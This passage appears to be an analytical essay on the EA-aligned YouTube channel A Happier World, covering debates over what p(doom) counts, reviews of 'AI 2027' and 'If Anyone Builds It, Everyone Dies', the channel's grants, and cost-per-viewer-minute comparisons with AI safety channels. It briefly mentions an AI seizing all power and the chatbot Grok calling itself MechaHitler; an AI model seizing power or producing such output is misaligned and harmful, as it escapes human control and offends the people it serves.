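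Other critics were much blunter. Adam Scholl, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *You Better Mechanize*, called full automation "one of the most harmful possible aims to pursue". The founders answered their critics that November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument to respond to, and turned to a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

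### What p(doom) covers

Two months after the Mechanize post, Willems joined a discussion of how Robins had arrived at a p(doom) of 2.76 percent. Robins started with an estimate of about 31 percent and reduced it for several reasons. He made the largest reduction, dividing the estimate by five, because of a study in which sceptical forecasters gave AI a 0.12 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Without that step, his answer would have been almost 14 percent.

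Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, objected that the question was about literal extinction. He put his own p(doom) at 20 to 30 percent but the chance of extinction below 5 percent. This surprised Willems, who had thought p(doom) was about literal extinction. Wildeford explained that he also counts futures in which people survive, possibly with nice lives, but lose power over their fate.

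Willems checked the study and replied about eight hours later. Its definition also covered "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. So Wildeford had misdescribed the question. Willems was also wrong to think the definition sounded similar to the classic one. Lukas Finnveden replied that an AI could seize all power and still keep more than a million people alive, since doing so would take few of its resources. Jhrosenberg, one of the study's organizers, says in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but struggled to find satisfying criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia.

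| Outcome | Literal extinction | The study's definition | Ord's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer than a million people are left, for a million years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Billions live under a permanent tyranny in a rich economy | No | No | Yes |

Willems also warned that the study had deliberately recruited sceptics, so its 0.12 percent figure is weak evidence about superforecasters in general. He was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes 22 participants chosen because they disagreed, and the concerned group's figure was 20 percent. But the correction makes little difference, since the median superforecaster in Karger and colleagues' study gave 0.38 percent for extinction, which is three times as high but still tiny.

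Explaining his confusion, Willems said he knew that existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but "never took that second part seriously" because he assumed that a loss of control would lead to extinction anyway. He called this "probably naive". This assumption may also explain why his book review puts extinction first and lock-in so far down, since lock-in is much less of a worry if every AI takeover ends in extinction. Yet his channel had given a whole episode to lock-in and had used Ord's full definition in the threats video.

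### Books and scenarios for newcomers

"AI 2027" is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes people within a few years. A critic on LessWrong later complained that the title sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. A member of the project replied that the scenario was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Willems understood the complaint but thought the scenario was "great", since he doubted that the alternative titles would have drawn as much attention. He thought timelines were probably longer, but guessed that the scenario did more good than harm as long as readers understood the dangers and found the events believable. However, readers who remember only the year may dismiss the whole argument if 2027 passes uneventfully.

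He judged *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, in much the same way. He tried to read it as a layperson would and thought it did a really great job. He liked its length for people new to the topic. When a critic listed complaints, Willems asked whether the authors' choices would make more sense to someone who shared their premises.

A reader can praise the book as an introduction without agreeing with its title. Buck (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, called its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but was not persuaded by the book's thesis. Kraus (2025) put the main objection in the title of another review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Willems doesn't say in these comments how likely he thinks the catastrophe is.

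### The comments and the videos compared

Willems urges the same caution in his comments as the presenters do in the videos. The presenter of the threats video recommends caution because experts disagree, and Willems asks Mechanize to be cautious too. He also doubts himself in a forum thread as readily as the presenters do on screen, and he is polite to people whose work he thinks might be disastrous.

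But the worries in his comments differ from those in the threats video. In the video, the danger is a machine with a badly chosen goal, and OpenAI and DeepMind appear as the makers of impressive software. In the comments, he worries about companies racing each other, some of them with founders from his own movement. He has yet to cover this concern in a full-length episode, and his long video of 2026 is about wastewater. In April 2023, probably within weeks of writing that the EA and LessWrong community might only have made AI more dangerous, he ended the book series by directing viewers to the job board of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization.

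## Video as outreach: aims, funding and results

Willems wants his videos to change what people do, so he sends viewers to a job board. In his April 2024 appeal, he said he hoped viewers would look for careers with more impact, give to effective charities and eat fewer animal products. He thought many people on YouTube would be open to these ideas, but that very few videos presented them. He guessed that a channel with even a fraction of the reach of Kurzgesagt, which had almost 20 million subscribers, might lead dozens of people into high-impact careers.

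Willems's main measure of progress was how long people kept watching. YouTube's algorithm favours videos that hold attention, and a viewer who leaves after a minute has probably learned little. He also wanted to publish more often, since each new video gives the algorithm another chance to recommend the channel. To work faster, he planned videos of five to ten minutes with more filming and less animation, and he hoped to hire freelancers, starting with a producer.

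A video maker who picks subjects for their entertainment value can drift away from the problems they care about most. Willems limited himself to subjects related to effective altruism, but that still left him a wide choice.

In 2023 Willems asked EA Forum users to take a survey on what might be holding the channel back. He especially wanted answers from people who had never seen it, though he expected them to need about half an hour. Few strangers will spend that long on a channel they don't know, and the forum's readers already know the ideas the videos are supposed to introduce. He also compiled a public spreadsheet of video makers who share EA values. One forum user couldn't work out what to watch on a listed TikTok account that was largely about juggling. Willems replied that the people on the list didn't necessarily make videos about EA and that he would probably add a column showing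 which did.

### Grants and a refusal

Willems got his first grant, $24,000, in April 2021, when the channel had one video. It came from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which pays for projects that build up the movement. In the EAIF's *May 2021* (2021), fund manager Buck Shlegeris wrote that the pandemic video had impressed him a lot and that he hoped the grant would give Willems the time and incentive to get better. For the rest of his reasoning, he referred readers to another grant in the same round, $30,000 for a new channel called Rational Animations.

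Shlegeris had in mind Robert Miles's AI safety videos, which he thought did a lot of good by introducing people to the subject and by giving an extra hour of it to people who had already heard five. He expected that Rational Animations would most likely never produce much strong content, but that its makers would still learn skills other EA projects could use. If they applied again, he planned to judge them mostly on quality rather than on views or subscribers.

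The fund renewed Willems's grant before the end of the year. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists $65,500 for a top-up and twelve months' salary, bringing the total of his two 2021 grants to $89,500. The fund made the second grant because some of his videos had been very well received in the EA community and the movement could use people with video-making experience. At least one more grant must have followed, since the fund supported him until 1 March 2024, with some gaps. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023) explains that the fund then gave its payout reports a lower priority and put basic information about all its grants in a public database.

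By 2023 the fund was also short of money. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022. The fund had accepted 78.5 percent of applications in late 2021. It accepted 51 percent in 2022 and 43 percent in early 2023, not counting applications it rejected without a full evaluation. Between June 2023 and March 2024 the figure was 28 percent, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

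Willems applied again in January 2024 and learned on 8 March that the fund wouldn't renew his grant. The fund gave no reasons, but he suspected that his slow output, the channel's uncertain prospects and the higher bar had counted against him. A grant to another small channel from the same period makes this plausible. The fund gave Astra Kamratowski $7,716 for two animated videos, though Zhang and colleagues say its managers were fairly pessimistic that the videos would be good or popular enough to justify the cost directly. They made the grant mainly to find out whether they were wrong. That reasoning suits a channel with two videos, but the managers had much less left to find out about A Happier World after fourteen long videos and three years of funding.

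That April Willems asked for $55,000 for a year's work on Manifund, a site where donors can fund charitable projects directly. He promised at least six long videos and a short one every month. He first set the minimum funding at $10,000, then cut it to $2,500, because money pledged to an unsuccessful appeal stays in the donor's Manifund balance and can't be withdrawn.

The appeal raised $2,790, about 5 percent of the target. Willems told donors that this paid for a little over a month of full-time work on the wastewater video, which still lacked music and a lot of footage at the end of that time. He closed the appeal, paused fundraising indefinitely and looked for a job.

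### The audience in April 2024

Each of the 14 long videos had between 1,000 and 13,000 views by then, so the threats video, the only one to discuss AI at length, had at most 13,000. The whole channel gained 29,904 views and 432 subscribers in 2022, and 39,795 views and 1,776 subscribers in 2023. Willems warned that he had sometimes bought ads, which pushed these numbers up.

He put more trust in average view duration, which rose from 2 minutes 19 seconds in 2022 to 3 minutes 35 seconds in 2023. The videos averaged 11 minutes 40 seconds, so viewers went from watching about 20 percent of a video to about 31 percent. The later figure is respectable, since the first two videos from AI in Context, a far bigger channel about AI risk, held viewers for 29 and 35 percent of their length. A Happier World's main problem was getting people to click on its videos.

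Willems had also hoped to work faster. He had made 14 long videos and 26 short ones in the three years since April 2021. In the appeal he gives his output as about 2.4 long videos and 1.4 short ones "per month", which would add up to some 86 long videos and 50 short ones. He must have meant 2.4 months per long video and 1.4 months per short one, which fits both totals. In the same post he also wrote that he made less than one video every two months.

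The evidence that viewers acted on the videos is limited. Several of Willems's friends from outside the movement gave to effective charities after watching, and hundreds of viewers clicked on links to charities, but he doesn't know how much those viewers gave. If 500 people clicked, they would have had to donate an average of $220 each to match the cost of two years' work at his 2024 budget. He thinks the most interesting effects are very hard to measure. This is probably true, since someone who changes career because of a video may do so years later and never tell him.

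### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a way to compare channels by what a dollar buys. (Austin is Austin Chen, who had wished Willems luck under the Manifund appeal.) Their unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

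The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and higher for viewers with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. Abramovitch and Austin divide the result by the videos' cost, including the makers' unpaid time, and subtract any revenue from that cost.

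They found that good AI safety channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch videos would yield 10 minutes per dollar before adjustment. Buying YouTube ads for an existing video would yield about 8.

A Happier World wasn't among the channels they rated, and Willems didn't calculate its viewer-minutes per dollar, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Multiplying each year's views by that year's average duration gives about 69,000 minutes for 2022 and 143,000 for 2023, or 212,000 in total. The grants for those two years are less certain. The 2021 renewal was for $65,500, including the top-up, and Willems put the cost of a year's work in 2024 at $55,000. At those rates, two years would cost between $110,000 and $131,000, so the channel produced about 1.6 to 1.9 viewer-minutes per dollar.

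Even this estimate is probably too high. If the average viewing time covers only the long videos but the view count includes the short ones, the calculation counts three minutes of viewing for a clip that lasts less than one. Willems also reported only about 300 public watch hours over the past year, a tenth of what he needed to receive donations through YouTube. The 2023 figures imply nearly 2,400. Part of the gap may exist because he released most of the 2023 videos before that twelve-month period began, and because YouTube doesn't count minutes from ads or from its feed of short videos towards the threshold. But if 300 hours is the better measure of interest in the channel, a dollar bought about 0.3 minutes of viewing.

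The result would still be weak after adjusting for quality. Abramovitch and Austin gave Rational Animations 4 for its audience and every channel except Miles's less than 0.5 for fidelity. With the same marks and a perfect score for alignment, A Happier World's figure would at most double, to just under 4. A donor who cares only about AI should give most of the videos almost no credit for alignment, since a video about mosquitoes does nothing for AI safety. Someone who also cares about malaria and farmed animals would score them much higher, and those broader concerns are closer to Willems's aims.

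One of his donors, Anton Makiievskyi, thought the price of people's attention was already good at the channel's current size and could improve at least tenfold. At $55,000 a year, a viewer-minute in 2023 cost about 39 cents, compared with Abramovitch and Austin's figure of 12 cents for ads. A tenfold improvement would bring the price to about 4 cents, well below the figure for ads but still several times what the good AI safety channels pay.

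### Objections to the method

Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok videos about AI safety, immediately disputed Abramovitch and Austin's estimate that his TikTok channel produced 18 adjusted minutes per dollar. He said they had underestimated its watch time by a factor of ten and had counted $24,000 in costs when he had done only four weeks of work at $2,000 a week. His corrected figure was 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch stood by the cost, arguing that Trazzi had been posting for thirteen weeks and that unpaid weeks count too. Miles thought Abramovitch and Austin had overestimated his funding and left out the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile, so his score should be 12 to 15 times higher.

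Errors this large make the ranking of the leading channels unreliable. They matter less for A Happier World because, even with the generous marks above, it would need to do about 40 times better to reach 150.

Trazzi also thought that some channels had inflated their views with ads. Austin replied that paying to distribute a video is as reasonable as paying to make one, though he agreed that ads tend to reach less interested people. That is a reason to trust A Happier World's duration figures more than its view counts, as Willems did.

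A few days later Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, argued that minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. His best example is a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that was entirely about emailing politicians. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video, also made with the campaign group ControlAI, had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believes it led to far fewer emails. He suggested multiplying views by the share that lead to a successful action, and giving extra credit to original work and to whatever the field is short of. He would also compare podcasts with podcasts and explainers with explainers.

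Counting actions works better when a video asks for something specific. It also favours actions that are quick and easy to count, such as sending an email, over those that take more commitment, such as changing career. Trazzi accepts that some videos are only the first step in a change that takes years. Willems's videos spend most of their length explaining a problem, then suggest what to do about it. On Trazzi's approach, the hundreds of clicks on charity links would count for more than the minutes watched. The book series would get little credit for originality, though it may have reached people who would never read MacAskill's or Ord's book.

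### A bet on a rare success

In 2024, Willems judged that the channel had "likely not been very cost-effective" so far. He called funding it a form of hit-based giving, in which a donor accepts that most projects will fail because a rare success can make up for the failures. Liron, host of the AI podcast Doom Debates, similarly argued that Abramovitch and Austin's method undervalues young channels that might grow quickly. Abramovitch answered that every creator expects to grow, so it is fairer to make small grants, measure the results and give more to whatever works.

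Spent on YouTube ads, Willems's $55,000 would buy about 440,000 viewer-minutes. By the end of 2025, people had watched the first AI in Context video for about 84 million minutes. Leaving quality aside, a year of A Happier World would match the ads in expected viewing time if it had a 1 in 200 chance of a success that big. To match a good AI safety channel at 150 minutes per dollar, it would need a chance of about 1 in 10. After 14 videos with no more than 13,000 views each, 1 in 200 might be a fair estimate, but 1 in 10 is far too high.

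Speculative grants to video channels can succeed, as Rational Animations shows. Shlegeris had doubted it would produce much, but by 2025 it had more views than any other channel Abramovitch and Austin examined. The fund's first grants to Rational Animations and A Happier World totaled $54,000. It would be unfair to call the 2021 grant to Willems a mistake just because his channel stayed small. But the same reasoning supports the refusal in 2024, since a fund that makes many small, speculative grants can't keep renewing all of them.

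Rational Animations had spent $4,395,132 by September 2025, more than all the other channels in the comparison combined, and it came eighth in adjusted minutes per dollar. Its growth is weak evidence of what Willems could have done alone on $55,000 a year.

AI in Context started later and grew much faster. 80,000 Hours launched it in 2025, and the team expected its first video, about the "AI 2027" scenario, to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) reported that it had passed 10 million views and that the second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had passed 3 million. Abramovitch and Austin estimated that the first video cost $126,000, including staff time. The team later put the cost at about $160,000.

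The table uses the higher figure. Michael Dickens calculated the views per dollar for Rational Animations and Drew Spartz's channel, AI Species, in a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's post. The other rows follow from the figures above and the team's estimate of $174,000 for the second video.

| Channel | Cost, including the makers' time | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A Happier World, 2022 and 2023 | $110,000 to $131,000 (estimate) | 0.5 to 0.6 |
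| Rational Animations, to September 2025 | $4.4 million | 5 |
| AI in Context, second video, to March 2026 | $174,000 | Over 17 |
| AI Species, to September 2025 | $200,000 | 35 |
| AI in Context, first video, to March 2026 | $160,000 | Over 60 |

A comparison like this makes video outreach look more effective than it is, because people notice the channels that succeed. Jamie Harris pointed out in a comment on Abramovitch and Austin's post that judging the whole approach would require including the channels that collapsed or never gained much of an audience. A Happier World should be counted among them, and there are probably others that nobody has written about.

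The AI in Context videos support Willems's turn to storytelling more than his hope of publishing faster. AI in Context's first two videos took nine and eleven weeks to make, close to his own average of one every two and a half months. But its team had a professional film crew and a newsletter with 500,000 subscribers to announce the launch, while Willems usually wrote, filmed and edited by himself. The team also found a way to film AI risk, by telling a scenario as a story and playing it out on a board game.

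In March 2026 they released a third video, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd said they had been approaching their central message indirectly and wanted to present at least one complete argument for existential risk from AI, which they had tried to do in part of the threats video. By then they had a full-time director and an operations associate, and had contracted a second editor and animator. The argument was still hard to get across. Under the announcement, one commenter asked whether the video was too technical for a general audience, and another couldn't tell why the AI in the story acted as it did.
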